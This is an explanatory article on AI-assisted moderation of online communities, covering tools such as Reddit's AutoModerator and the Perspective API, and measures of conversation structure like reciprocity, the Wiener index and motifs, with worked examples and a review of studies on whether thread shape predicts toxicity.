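# AI-Assisted Moderation of Online Communities and the Use of Conversation Structure

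## What is AI-assisted moderation, and what could the shape of a conversation add to it?

AI-assisted moderation is the use of software to help decide what happens to posts, and to the people who write them, in an online community such as a forum, a newspaper's comment section, or a thread on a microblogging site. Sometimes the software acts alone and deletes a comment seconds after it appears. More cautious communities have it flag or sort comments and leave the decision to a person. Most of this software takes the text of a comment as input and returns a score or a verdict.

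Researchers have also tried using conversation structure as an input, meaning the pattern of who replies to whom, how often, in what order and how fast. A program can distinguish two people who answer each other thirty times in an hour from thirty people who each answer the same question once, without using the text of the comments. It is less clear whether this information helps moderators.

### Who moderates, and what they can do

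Reddit, a US discussion site made up of many thousands of separate communities, is a convenient example. Users vote posts up or down, which changes how prominently the posts appear, and report those they think break a rule. Volunteer moderators write and enforce each community's rules, and paid staff enforce a site-wide policy. The volunteers do most of the work, according to the Terms of Service Report that Reddit filed in California for the last quarter of 2023.

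Software played a large part even then. In those three months, people and programs flagged about 7.1 million posts, comments and messages as possible harassment, and automation alone flagged about 6 million of these. Among the flagged items that were removed, AutoModerator, a program that volunteers configure for their own community, was the first to remove about 1.49 million. Human volunteers removed about 784,000, Reddit's central automation 624,000, the original authors 341,000 and Reddit's staff 33,000. Not every flagged item broke a rule, so these figures measure activity rather than accuracy.

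Besides removing a post, moderators can hide it, so that readers must click to see it or cannot see it until someone has reviewed it. They, or the site's ranking software, can also down-rank it, showing it lower or to fewer people. Moderators can limit how often anyone may comment, or bar new accounts. Some Reddit communities keep out accounts below a certain age or "karma", a running score that reflects other users' votes. Social Media Today's *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (2026) quotes Reddit calling such thresholds "invisible barriers" for new users.

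Some moderation actions apply to the person. For many breaches of its sitewide policy, Reddit starts with a warning, followed by a three-day suspension, a seven-day suspension and finally a permanent ban. Prompts come earlier, while the writer can still change the draft. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Reddit's Post Guidance now checks the links in a draft against the community's rules and warns the writer before the post goes live. A related feature, Post Check, warns people that a draft probably breaks a rule but lets them publish it anyway, according to *A Reddit a mesterséges intelligencia kezébe adná a moderációt*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. Moderators can also reward a good answer by pinning it to the top of a thread, giving its writer a badge or saying thank you.

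Moderators use some of these actions far more often than others. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, counted 1,507 deleted posts, 1,289 hidden posts, 1,526 deleted accounts, 19 suspensions and 35 warnings on its own support forum during 2025. The counts don't include prompts or rewards.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest automated moderator is a list of forbidden words. Volunteers who set up Reddit's AutoModerator write rules that remove a comment or hold it for review if it contains a certain phrase or matches a pattern of characters. The chat service Discord has a similar tool, with ready-made and custom word lists that can block a message and alert the moderators. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others, some of whom ran communities with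 millions of subscribers, according to MIT Technology Review. They found that moderators relied heavily on AutoModerator but needed better ways to audit it so that they could tune its rules.

A text classifier scores a post by its words, using a statistical model instead of a hand-written list. Its developers collect comments, have people label each one (as toxic or acceptable, for example), and adjust the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model then scores new comments, and the site acts on those above a threshold it has chosen. The improvement over word lists can be small. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues used records of past removals in Reddit communities to build tables of words and phrases, each scored by how strongly it was associated with removal. The tables performed about as well as neural moderation models. They also revealed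 standards that communities applied without stating them.

Large language models let moderators write a rule in ordinary prose, such as "no medical advice", instead of supplying a word list or thousands of labelled examples. The model is given the rule and a post, and judges whether the post breaks the rule.

Reddit's Rules Hub, announced in August 2026, works this way. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), it assesses posts and comments against the intent of a community's rule, and will eventually take over only the enforcement functions of AutoModerator. Volunteers choose which rules to automate. Social Media Today reports that they also choose whether a post that breaks a rule is sent to a review queue, filtered or removed, and that they can preview the effect beforehand and read logs afterwards. The tool is optional and, according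 to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), will be released more widely later in 2026, after trials in more than 700 communities. Reactions from the trials were mixed. PCWPlus reports that one tester found the tool unpredictable and that another team of moderators trusted it only to flag posts for review. Neither remark provides a measured error rate, which a volunteer would want before switching on automatic removal.

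YouTube uses similar technology in a milder way. Its channel owners can now group comments by topic or meaning and then review, answer or delete them (Hutchinson, *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering*, 2026).

### The Perspective API

Many researchers have used a text classifier called the Perspective API as their measuring instrument. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, developed it and credits Google's Counter Abuse Technology team as its partner. An API is a service that other programs can call over the internet. A site sends Perspective some text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service has been free since its launch in 2017 and covers 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues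 (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

Perspective still runs, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help to sites that have to move. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. On Discourse's support forum, operators who relied on Perspective were advised to switch to a general language model. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so outsiders will still be able to check some past results.

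The score is less reliable than its precision suggests. Jigsaw normalised it against a collection that was half toxic and half not, so it does not give the probability that a comment in a real forum is toxic. Perspective also has no information about who wrote a text, to whom, or what came before, so a slur in an attack gets the same score as the same words between friends who have reclaimed the slur. Hartmann and colleagues gather the consequences from a decade of studies. For example, the model flags African-American English too readily, and it gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw also retrained the model without reliably announcing it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

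A study of conversation structure that finds some reply pattern "predicts toxicity" may have found only that the pattern predicts Perspective's score.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a forum gets 1,000 comments in a day, and careful human readers would call 50 of them toxic. A classifier flags 60 comments, and 40 of those are among the 50. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The other 20 flags are false positives, which are acceptable comments flagged by mistake. The term also covers people and whole threads that a system wrongly flags. A lower threshold for flagging catches more of the toxic comments but usually also produces more false positives.

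Precision also depends on how common toxic comments are. If the same classifier is used on a calmer forum, where only 5 comments in 1,000 are toxic, and it still catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 2.1% of the acceptable ones, it will flag about 4 toxic comments and 21 acceptable ones. Its precision will then be 16%. With the same rates on a test set that is half toxic, its precision would be about 97%. A published precision therefore means little without the share of toxic comments in the data, and this is also true for a warning system that uses conversation structure.

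Researchers often combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one measure, F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For the first forum, F1 is 0.73. Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets from the US Congress. Hartmann and colleagues cite their finding that F1 never rose above 0.33 at any threshold. This is partly because political incivility is not quite what Jigsaw built the tool to detect, although researchers had used it for that purpose.

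False positives can also drive people away, a harm that the arithmetic leaves out. In late 2023 users appealed 12,970 sanctions for hateful content, and Reddit reversed 2,075 of them, or 16%. Nobody knows how many people with a good case never appealed, and some just leave. Gilbert (2026) moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert admits that the team has banned real people it believed were bots, and reports seeing people withdraw from the community after being falsely accused of using AI.

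### Prosocial moderation

Precision and recall measure how well a system finds posts to remove. A forum could score perfectly on both and still be inactive, because a forum where nobody posts has no toxic posts. Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that helps others or the group, such as support, thanks, advice and cooperation. Prosocial moderation tries to bring about helpful conversation as well as remove harmful posts. It therefore needs other measures, such as whether questions get good answers and whether newcomers come back, which a count of deletions doesn't show.

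The difference is more in purpose than in method. Gilbert explains that a good answer on AskHistorians takes a long time to write, while Reddit's voting system favours early comments, because they have longer to collect votes and the ranking then promotes them further. So the moderators delete jokes, bare links and short replies, most of them civil, to keep room for a proper answer. They remove a great deal for a prosocial end. The problem they face also comes from the timing and order of comments, and a toxicity score would not detect it.

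Written rules are another tool, but their effects are modest on their own. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) tracked communities that added a rule and found that perceptions of their governance improved immediately, but the effect had weakened after six months. In *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) treat moderation as emerging from moderators, members, rules and software together, and argue for AI tools that support moderators' judgement. Such a tool could display reply patterns to show how members deal with one another, as well as which comments break a rule.

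### The case for structure

The case for using conversation structure starts with the context that is lost when text is scored in isolation. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to consider who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, because that information separates abuse from counterspeech, the replies that push back against abuse and often look like it. They argue for adding context to the text. A purely structural method goes further by dropping the text and using only part of the context.

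A program that needs only the sender, recipient and time of each comment can run on Hindi and English alike, and it cannot penalize a dialect for its vocabulary. Counting replies also takes far less computing than running a language model over every comment. However, the same counts may not mean the same thing in every language or forum. Thirty quick exchanges between two people could be a quarrel in a politics forum and patient technical help in a programming one, and the type of forum may well affect their meaning more than the language does.

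A more ambitious use of conversation structure would be to warn moderators before a quarrel breaks out, so that they can step in. A classifier that looks for insults can flag one only after somebody has posted it. Structure could give earlier warning, but only if quarrels tend to build up in a recognisable way, for example with faster replies or a thread that narrows to two people. A language model can also look for signs of trouble in the wording of the first few comments.

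Conversation structure looked attractive partly because keyword lists and context-free scores were so crude. A language model that takes an entire thread as input can already weigh some of the context, so structural signals now have to improve on such a model, or do a comparable job more cheaply or more fairly. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that any tool that uses senders, targets and conversation history increases the amount of personal data stored about the people involved.

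One question is whether conversation structure predicts anything better than a good text model does, not just better than guesswork. Another is whether acting on the predictions helps. Even a correct prediction may not lead to a good outcome, because a moderator may rightly foresee a quarrel and lock the thread, which stops a useful discussion while the two people carry on elsewhere. A third question is whom such a system harms. Some people have unusual reply patterns for good reasons, and a system that flags those patterns can flag a volunteer who answers every newcomer's question, however kind the answers are.

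## How is the structure of a conversation measured?

In a small example thread on a baking forum, A posts a question about bread that keeps collapsing. B, C and D each reply to the post. Then A answers B, B answers A, and A answers B again. The thread has one post and six comments by four people, which is small enough to work out most of the common measures by hand.

| Comment | Writer | Answers | Steps from the post |
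|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A's post | 1 |
| 2 | C | A's post | 1 |
| 3 | D | A's post | 1 |
| 4 | A | B's comment 1 | 2 |
| 5 | B | A's comment 4 | 3 |
| 6 | A | B's comment 5 | 4 |

### Three diagrams of one thread

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) represents 1.18 million Twitter conversations in three ways. One is the reply tree, which has the original post as its root and connects each comment to the one it answers. For example, comments 1, 2 and 3 might reply directly to the post, while comments 4, 5 and 6 form a chain below comment 1.

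The reply graph is a diagram of people, with an arrow from each person to everyone they answered. Whoever draws it has to decide whether a reply to the post counts as a reply to its author. Here it does, so arrows run from B, C and D to A, and from A to B.

The follow graph has an arrow from each participant to every other participant they follow. The thread doesn't show who follows whom, so Saveski and colleagues ran a daily job that downloaded the friend and follower lists of everyone who had just tweeted in a conversation, except protected accounts. They then measured the graph's density, which is the share of possible follows that exist. In a conversation between A, B, C and D, if A and B followed each other and nobody else followed anyone, 2 of the 12 possible arrows would exist, a density of 0.17. The graph would also have three connected components, meaning groups with no links between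 them: A with B, C alone and D alone. Two further measures are modularity, which compares the number of follows inside groups with the number expected by chance, and embeddedness, which is the number of accounts that two people both follow.

Even the reply tree can be hard to recover. Menéame, a Spanish site where users vote on and discuss news stories, used to show comments as a flat list. In *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads*, Gómez, Kappen and colleagues (2012) rebuilt the trees from tags such as "#4", which users added to show which comment they were answering. A reply without a tag would have ended up in the wrong place in the tree.

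### Size, depth and width

Size is usually the number of comments, though some researchers count the post as well. Depth is the number of steps from the post to the farthest comment, which is 4 here. Width is the largest number of comments at any one depth. Three comments are one step from the post and one comment is at each later step, so the width is 3. Some studies also report the average depth of a comment, which is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/6 = 2 here.

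Two threads of the same size can have very different structures. *Characterizing the Structure of Online Conversations Across Reddit* (2022) distinguishes deep threads, where people pursue one point at length, from wide ones, where many people respond to the original post. Width is hard to separate from size. In Saveski and colleagues' data, the correlation between width and size was 0.97, against about 0.5 for depth and size, so a finding about wide threads may only reflect their size.

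The Wiener index, which chemists devised to describe the shape of molecules, is the average distance between all pairs of messages in the tree, including the post. The distance between two messages is the number of reply links on the path between them. Seven messages make 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairs. Six of these pairs are one link apart, six are two links apart, four are three links apart, three are four links apart and two are five links apart. The distances add up to 6 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 10 = 52, so the index is 52/21, or about 2.48.

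If all six comments had answered the post directly, six pairs would be one step apart and the other fifteen would be two steps apart, because the path between any two comments would run through the post. The index would then be 36/21, or about 1.71. A single chain of seven messages would give the maximum for a thread of this size, 56/21, or about 2.67. A tail of three comments is enough to bring this thread close to that maximum.

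That maximum rises with thread size. A chain of *n* messages has an index of (*n* + 1)/3, whereas a thread in which everyone answers the post stays below 2 at any size. Comparing the index across threads of different sizes can therefore be misleading. In *Characterizing Conversation Patterns in Reddit*, Choi, Han and colleagues (2015) found an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 63.44 in about 700,000 threads. But 73% of those threads had fewer than ten messages, so none of these could have scored above 3.33.

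The terminology is also confusing. Choi and colleagues call the average distance "virality", while *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (2026) uses "Wiener index" for the sum of the distances. For this thread, the average is 2.48 and the sum is 52.

### Three formulas for reciprocity, and some rivals

Reciprocity is the extent to which people reply to those who reply to them. *To Thread or Not to Thread* (Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner, 2017) gives three formulas for it, all based on the reply graph.

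The simplest measure is the share of arrows that have a partner in the opposite direction, *r* = *E*↔/*E*, where *E* is the number of arrows and *E*↔ is the number with such a partner. The example has four arrows: B to A, C to A, D to A and A to B. Only B to A and A to B are partners, so *r* = 2/4 = 0.5.

Some arrows would have partners even if people chose at random whom to answer, and this happens more often in a crowded graph. The second formula corrects for that with the density of the reply graph, *ā* = *E*/(*N*(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of people. Here *ā* = 4/(4 × 3) = 0.33. The corrected reciprocity is

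ρ = (*r* − *ā*)/(1 − *ā*) = (0.5 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.25.

A value of 0 means no more reciprocity than chance would produce, and 1 means that every arrow is matched by one in the opposite direction. The correction halves the score in this tiny thread. It makes little difference in large, sparse graphs, and Aragón and colleagues found *r* and ρ indistinguishable on Menéame.

The third formula accounts for how often people answered each other. It is *r*w = *W*↔/*W*, where *W* is the total number of replies, here 6. For each pair of people, *W*↔ counts the smaller of their two reply totals twice, once for each direction. A answered B twice, and B answered A twice (once under the post and once under comment 4), so *W*↔ = 2 + 2 = 4. C and D got no answer, so they add nothing to *W*↔. The weighted reciprocity is 4/6, or 0.67.

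Taking the smaller count matters when one person writes most of the replies. Suppose two people exchange six replies, five from one and one from the other. The weighted formula gives (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33. Choi and colleagues instead count every reply between two people who have answered each other at least once, so their measure gives 1. It would not distinguish a balanced conversation from one person pestering another who answered once.

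Other papers count pairs of people instead of arrows. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, uses the share of pairs within a thread who replied to each other. In the example, that is one pair out of three, or 0.33, compared with 0.5 when counting arrows. The gap can be large on real data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) counts arrows on the same site and reports a reciprocity of 0.197, from 70,145 arrows between 63,246 pairs. Only 6,899 of those pairs can have replied to each other, so counting pairs would give 0.11. *@GrokSet* (2026), which covers threads where people and a language model talk together, adds a stricter measure, "consistent reciprocity", meant to identify sustained exchanges.

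Whether to count replies to the post matters even more. Saveski and colleagues left them out when they studied pairs of users. Doing the same in the example leaves only the arrows from A to B and from B to A, so *r* is 1.

### Who talks most, and how fast

A participation pattern is the way comments are shared among people. The usual summary is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for unequal incomes. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person out of many contributes nearly everything. For *n* people who wrote *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on up to *x*ₙ comments, it is

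*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ).

In the example, A and B wrote two comments each, and C and D wrote one each. Four pairs of people differ by one comment, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 8. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 6 = 48, which makes *G* 0.17. Counting A's post as a contribution raises *G* to 14/56, or 0.25. Short threads can't have a very high *G*. If four people write six comments between them and each writes at least one, *G* can't exceed 0.25, however they divide the rest.

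Choi and colleagues also report a Gini coefficient, but they calculate it from the number of replies each message received. The post received three replies, comments 1, 4 and 5 received one each, and the others received none, which gives 0.57. This coefficient measures how far replies concentrate on a few messages, so it doesn't show whether a few people wrote most of the messages.

Saveski and colleagues measured speed by recording the time from the original tweet to each reply, the gap between one reply and the next, and the average gap in the first and second halves of the opening replies. Comparing the two halves can show whether a conversation is speeding up. Choi and colleagues measured speed with one number, which they called responsiveness. They took the wait in minutes between each comment and the message it answered, dropped outliers, and averaged the inverses of the waits. The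 mean over their Reddit threads was 0.32, from which they inferred an average wait of about three minutes.

Responsiveness is the average of the inverses of the reply times, so the fastest replies dominate it. A high value therefore doesn't imply a short average wait. For example, two replies that arrive after 1 minute and 100 minutes have a responsiveness of 0.505. Inverting this gives a wait of about two minutes, but the average wait is 50.5 minutes.

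Ranking conversations by speed gives different results from ranking them by depth. In Choi and colleagues' data, the most responsive communities were mostly devoted to photographs, music and other material that prompts quick reactions, while those with the highest Wiener index were mostly for discussion. IAmA, where people take questions from other users, ranked first for both size and speed but had a middling Wiener index of about 2.7.

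### Motifs

Motifs, which are small recurring patterns of interaction, preserve some of the order of events that whole-thread averages lose. In *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences*, Weld, Pearson and colleagues (2025) counted eight types of motif in 2.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Four begin with a post whose writer gets a reply, answers a reply, upvotes a reply, or downvotes a reply. The other four are the same but begin with a comment. Weld and colleagues divided each community's counts by its total number of interactions to compare busy communities with quiet ones.

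The baking thread contains "posts, gets a reply, replies back" once, when A answers B's first comment. The version that starts with a comment occurs twice, in comments 1, 4 and 5 and in comments 4, 5 and 6. Neither C nor D completes either pattern.

Zhang, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Online Public Discussions through Patterns of Participant Interactions*, took a broader approach to Facebook discussions. They extended the reply tree by grouping comments under the people who wrote them, and added "likes" and other reactions, so that silent readers count as participants too. From this they derived 454 features, many of them based on five motifs:

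- Reciprocity: someone gets a reply and responds to it.
- External reciprocity: a third person responds to that reply instead.
- Dyadic interaction: everything two people direct at each other over the whole discussion.
- Incoming triad: two people respond to the same person.
- Outgoing triad: one person responds to two others.

A is at the centre of three incoming triads, because B, C and D all replied to A and they make three pairs. There are no outgoing triads, since A replied only to B. If reactions are counted, an incoming triad can also show divisiveness, for example when one person likes a comment and another argues with it.

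An even simpler method, which Zhang and colleagues take from Backstrom and colleagues, uses only the order in which people speak. Each participant gets a number in order of arrival, so A is 0, B is 1, C is 2 and D is 3. The thread becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 0. A long run of alternating 0s and 1s means two people have taken over the conversation.

### How a thread grows

The measures so far describe a thread that already exists. Gómez and colleagues instead modelled how one grows, treating it as a tree that gains one comment at a time and asking which message the next comment will answer. Every message gets a score with up to three parts:

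score = α × (links the message already has) + τ^age + β (for the original post only).

The α term stands for popularity, since comments that have drawn replies tend to draw more. The τ term stands for novelty and shrinks as a message ages, because τ lies between 0 and 1. Age is counted in comments instead of minutes. The bonus β reflects people's attachment to the original post. A message's chance of getting the next reply is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

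Gómez and colleagues fitted α, τ and β to threads from Slashdot (a US technology news site), Barrapunto (its Spanish counterpart), Menéame, and English Wikipedia's discussion pages. A's last comment in the baking thread would have about a 6% chance of getting the next reply with Slashdot's fitted values, and about 20% with Wikipedia's, because novelty matters much more on Wikipedia and popularity has no detectable effect there. Slashdot and Barrapunto ran the same software, yet Slashdot's users favoured popular comments while Barrapunto's favoured new ones. A community's habits can evidently shape its threads as much as the page design does.

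The model did less well on Menéame, where real threads ran deeper than the simulated ones. While studying a change in the site's layout, Aragón and colleagues noticed long chains in which two people alternated. The original model couldn't represent this pattern because it didn't track who wrote each message. Their extended version first chooses the next writer, who is either a newcomer or an earlier participant. Each reply a participant has received doubles their chance of being chosen. The model then adds a bonus, κ, to every message that answered that person. If B writes next in the baking thread, A's two answers to B get the bonus.

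Adding authors and reciprocity to the model cut the largest gap between the real and simulated distributions of comment depth from 0.251 to 0.063. Aragón and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0041 and say that the test accepts the model, but by the usual convention a value that low counts against it. The large improvement still suggests that much of the depth on Menéame came from people returning to answer those who had replied to them, though the model doesn't explain why they returned.

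### The same numbers for help and for a quarrel

Suppose B's first comment asks how hot the oven was. A says 220 degrees, B suggests baking longer at 200, and A reports that the loaf held up and thanks B. Now suppose B's first comment instead calls A an idiot for opening the oven door. A tells B to read the question properly, B says A can't write a question, and A tells B to get lost.

Both conversations have a depth of 4, a width of 3, an *r* of 0.5, a ρ of 0.25, a weighted reciprocity of 0.67 and a Wiener index of 2.48. The motifs made of replies are also identical, and so are the measures of speed if the comments arrive at the same times. Downvotes or the follow graph might distinguish the two conversations, although a follow graph can mislead because friends sometimes quarrel and strangers sometimes help each other.

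There is also evidence that threads can grow deep without becoming heated. In *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations*, Shi and Morstatter (2026) analysed about 17 million Reddit posts from 2023. They matched posts whose titles stated a cause and effect, such as "How day trading made me poor", with otherwise similar posts whose titles did not. The causal titles led to deeper threads, though matching can't rule out every other difference between the posts. The emotions in the comments differed little. In a selection of early exchanges that Shi and Morstatter read, people explained their reasoning and described their own experiences. A moderator who took depth as a sign of anger would have misread many of these threads.

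## Do hostile conversations have a recognisable shape?

On average, hostile threads differ in structure from civil ones, but the differences are modest, and some may come from a thread's topic or length. The most detailed evidence is still the Twitter study by Saveski and colleagues. It covers 1.18 million conversations that began with tweets from or mentioning either five US news outlets (between May 2018 and May 2019) or 1,430 candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. Most of the material is therefore political argument, on a site that has since become X.

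Saveski and colleagues scored every tweet with Perspective and labelled it toxic if the score passed 0.531, a threshold they tuned against human judgements. Three people judged each of 3,000 tweets, and they often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On tweets set aside for testing, the classifier's F1 was 0.63, so many of the labels are wrong. They measured a thread's toxicity as the share of its tweets above the threshold.

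### Who was hostile, and to whom

More than half of the users posted no toxic tweets (59% in the news collection and 56% in the election collection). People with a moderate number of toxic tweets contributed more of the total than the worst offenders did. If that is right, a site can't get rid of most toxicity by banning a few people. But the classifier may exaggerate how widely toxicity is spread among users, because wrongly flagging a few tweets in every hundred makes many civil people look mildly toxic.

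The pattern may also differ between sites. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, analysed nearly 500 million comments and found the most toxic behaviour among the most active users on Reddit, but among the least active on Wikipedia.

Saveski and colleagues then looked at about 17 million pairs of a tweet and a reply, leaving out replies to the opening tweet. In the news collection, 30% of replies to a toxic tweet were toxic, against 18% of replies to a non-toxic one. Toxic replies were also more common between strangers, where neither person followed the other. After a toxic tweet, 30% of strangers' replies were toxic, against 22% to 24% of replies from people with some connection. After a non-toxic tweet, the figures were 18% for strangers, 16% for people who followed the writer without being followed back, and 12% for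 people who followed each other.

Common friends, meaning accounts that both people followed, made a similar difference. A toxic tweet drew a toxic reply 31.5% of the time when the two people had one common friend, and 20.6% of the time when they had a hundred. Saveski and colleagues suggest that people have more to lose by being rude when mutual acquaintances may see it. But people who follow the same hundred accounts probably also agree about politics and have less to fight about, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

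### Deeper trees, but less toxicity with more back-and-forth

Larger, wider and deeper reply trees had a higher share of toxic tweets in both collections. Toxic threads also had sparser follow graphs, which split into more disconnected groups.

The Wiener index rises as people answer one another instead of the opening tweet. In the news collection, threads with a higher index were more toxic overall. But when Saveski and colleagues compared threads of similar size, larger news threads with a higher index were less toxic, and smaller ones showed no trend. In the election collection, threads with a higher index were less toxic at every size.

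Both results can be true because large threads tend to be more toxic and also have more room for back-and-forth. The invented figures below illustrate this for 200 threads.

| | Little back-and-forth | Much back-and-forth |
|---|---|---|
| Small threads | 80 threads, 10% toxic | 20 threads, 9% toxic |
| Large threads | 20 threads, 22% toxic | 80 threads, 17% toxic |
| All threads | 12.4% toxic | 15.4% toxic |

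In each row for a single thread size, the threads with more back-and-forth are less toxic. They look more toxic in the bottom row only because most of them are large.

Depth adds to the confusion because it measures only the longest branch. A politician's tweet might get 980 direct replies and one chain of 20 messages between two people. With a depth of 20, the thread would count as deep despite containing very little conversation. Its Wiener index would be only about 2.4, because nearly all the replies answer the politician. Saveski and colleagues didn't report the effect of depth separately for each thread size, so the link with depth may partly reflect size.

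Back-and-forth may go with less toxicity because insults rarely sustain a long exchange. Shankaran and Sharma (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, followed more than a million comments in eight Reddit communities that tolerate profanity. A comment's toxicity depended more on the comment just before it than on earlier ones, and toxicity generally faded within two or three levels of replies. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024), which covers the conversations that follow replies to hateful posts, found however that people came back more often after an antisocial reply than after a prosocial one. Exchanges with several turns still contained more prosocial posts than antisocial ones, so an insult may well provoke an answer without starting a long quarrel.

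### Predicting the rest of a thread

These all describe finished threads. Saveski and colleagues tested whether structure could give early warning of hostility by using a program to make predictions about the rest of a thread from its first ten replies.

Threads that start badly tend to continue badly, so a program could do well just by counting early insults. To prevent this, Saveski and colleagues grouped threads by the number of toxic tweets among the first ten replies, so that a thread with four was compared only with other threads with four. The program had to predict whether the rest of a thread would be more or less toxic than the median for its group, which guessing would get right half the time.

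With structural information alone, the program was right 61.6% of the time in the news collection and 59.9% in the election collection. The warning could come early, since half of the news conversations had ten replies within five minutes, though half of the election conversations took up to an hour to get that many. The reply graph was the most useful information in both collections, while the speed of replies and the order in which people arrived helped less.

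These are weak predictions, wrong for nearly four threads in ten. "More toxic than the median" also covers threads that are only slightly ruder than usual, which a moderator would probably leave alone. The structural information also went beyond who replied to whom and when, since it included users' political leanings, which Saveski and colleagues inferred from the links people shared.

Adding Perspective's scores for the early tweets brought accuracy to 61–64% in the news collection and 61–63% in the election collection, depending on how many early replies the program received. Structure did better than the scores alone, but programs that analyse the wording itself are harder to beat. The comparison put text at a disadvantage because grouping threads by their early toxic tweets had already removed much of what the scores could contribute, and the program never received the words themselves.

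Saveski and colleagues also tested the program on individuals. They took one toxic and one non-toxic tweet from the same conversation, along with what had happened up to each, and had the program pick the toxic one. Because both tweets came from the same conversation, the program could not use the subject of the opening tweet to tell them apart. The main results were 68% accuracy for news and 70.5% for the election, again compared with 50% for guessing.

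Those figures owe a good deal to text, although they are often described as showing the power of structure. The program's inputs included whether the tweet being answered was toxic, how often the two people had been toxic to each other, and whether the user had friends in common with people who had posted toxic tweets. All of this comes from Perspective. Without it, accuracy was much lower, at 53% in both collections for the reply's position in the tree and about 53% for the follow graph. When Saveski and colleagues added a further group of features, mostly counts of earlier toxic replies, accuracy rose to 71.2% and 73.7%.

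The test was also easier than real moderation. It excluded every tweet with a toxicity score between 0.25 and 0.75, where the hard cases are, and always paired one toxic tweet with one non-toxic one. Toxic replies are rarer in real threads, so precision there would be lower.

### Other sites and later years

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, asked whether such patterns hold elsewhere. They assembled about 500 million comments posted over 34 years on eight platforms, including Facebook, Reddit, Telegram, YouTube and Usenet, a discussion system older than the web. They too used Perspective, with a threshold of 0.6.

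In almost all of the 25 collections that Avalle and colleagues studied, longer threads had a higher share of toxic comments. The share fell with thread length only in Usenet's politics groups. When the researchers shuffled the toxicity labels among the comments, the upward trend almost always disappeared, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yet when Avalle and colleagues cut long threads into equal stretches, they found that the average share of toxic comments stayed about the same from beginning to end. Threads that lasted for more days or weeks weren't generally more toxic either. This counts against the idea that people gradually lose their tempers as the comments pile up. It seems more likely that something present from the start, such as a divisive subject, attracts both the comments and the insults.

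Sudden bursts of activity were a partial exception. In every collection but one, toxicity was higher at a thread's busiest moment than just before it. Speed is therefore worth watching, although it was one of the weaker predictors in the Twitter study.

The result for participation is more damaging to the case for structure. Avalle and colleagues divided the number of different people in each stretch of a thread by the number of comments. The ratio fell as threads went on, so fewer people were each writing more. It fell in almost the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads, which suggests that narrowing to a few people is normal in long threads and does little to distinguish hostile ones. The data leave out readers who saw the insults and decided not to join in.

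The most recent replication, *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026), covers a very different setting, GitHub, where programmers report bugs and propose changes to software. It examined 124,757 discussions from January 2024 to January 2025. A language model labelled each discussion, a second program picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people checked those. Only 946 discussions, or 0.76%, were toxic.

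GitHub discussions have no reply tree, so Rahman and colleagues drew an arrow from each writer to everyone they mentioned by name, and measured the longest chain of arrows. Of the discussions with no such chain, 0.71% were toxic, compared with 2.46% of those with chains of three steps and 3.11% of those with longer ones. The Twitter result points in the same direction, though the last figure here is based on eight toxic discussions. Long chains also need several comments, and Rahman and colleagues didn't compare discussions of equal length.

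Length had little to do with toxicity on GitHub. The median toxic discussion had four comments and the median non-toxic one had three. An earlier, much smaller GitHub study found medians of 11 for toxic discussions and 6 for non-toxic ones.

Discussions with a chain of three or more steps were toxic three or four times as often as usual, but flagging them would still be almost useless as an alarm. A moderator who flagged all 1,273 of these discussions would catch 33 toxic ones, giving a precision of 2.6% and a recall of 3.5%.

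The finding about strangers held up better. People with no role in a project wrote 58% of the comments in toxic discussions, compared with 44% overall. Toxicity was rarest, at 0.21%, where only the project's own contributors took part. It was most common, at 1.12%, where contributors wrote roughly half of the comments, so it seems to come from contact between the two groups, not just from the presence of outsiders.

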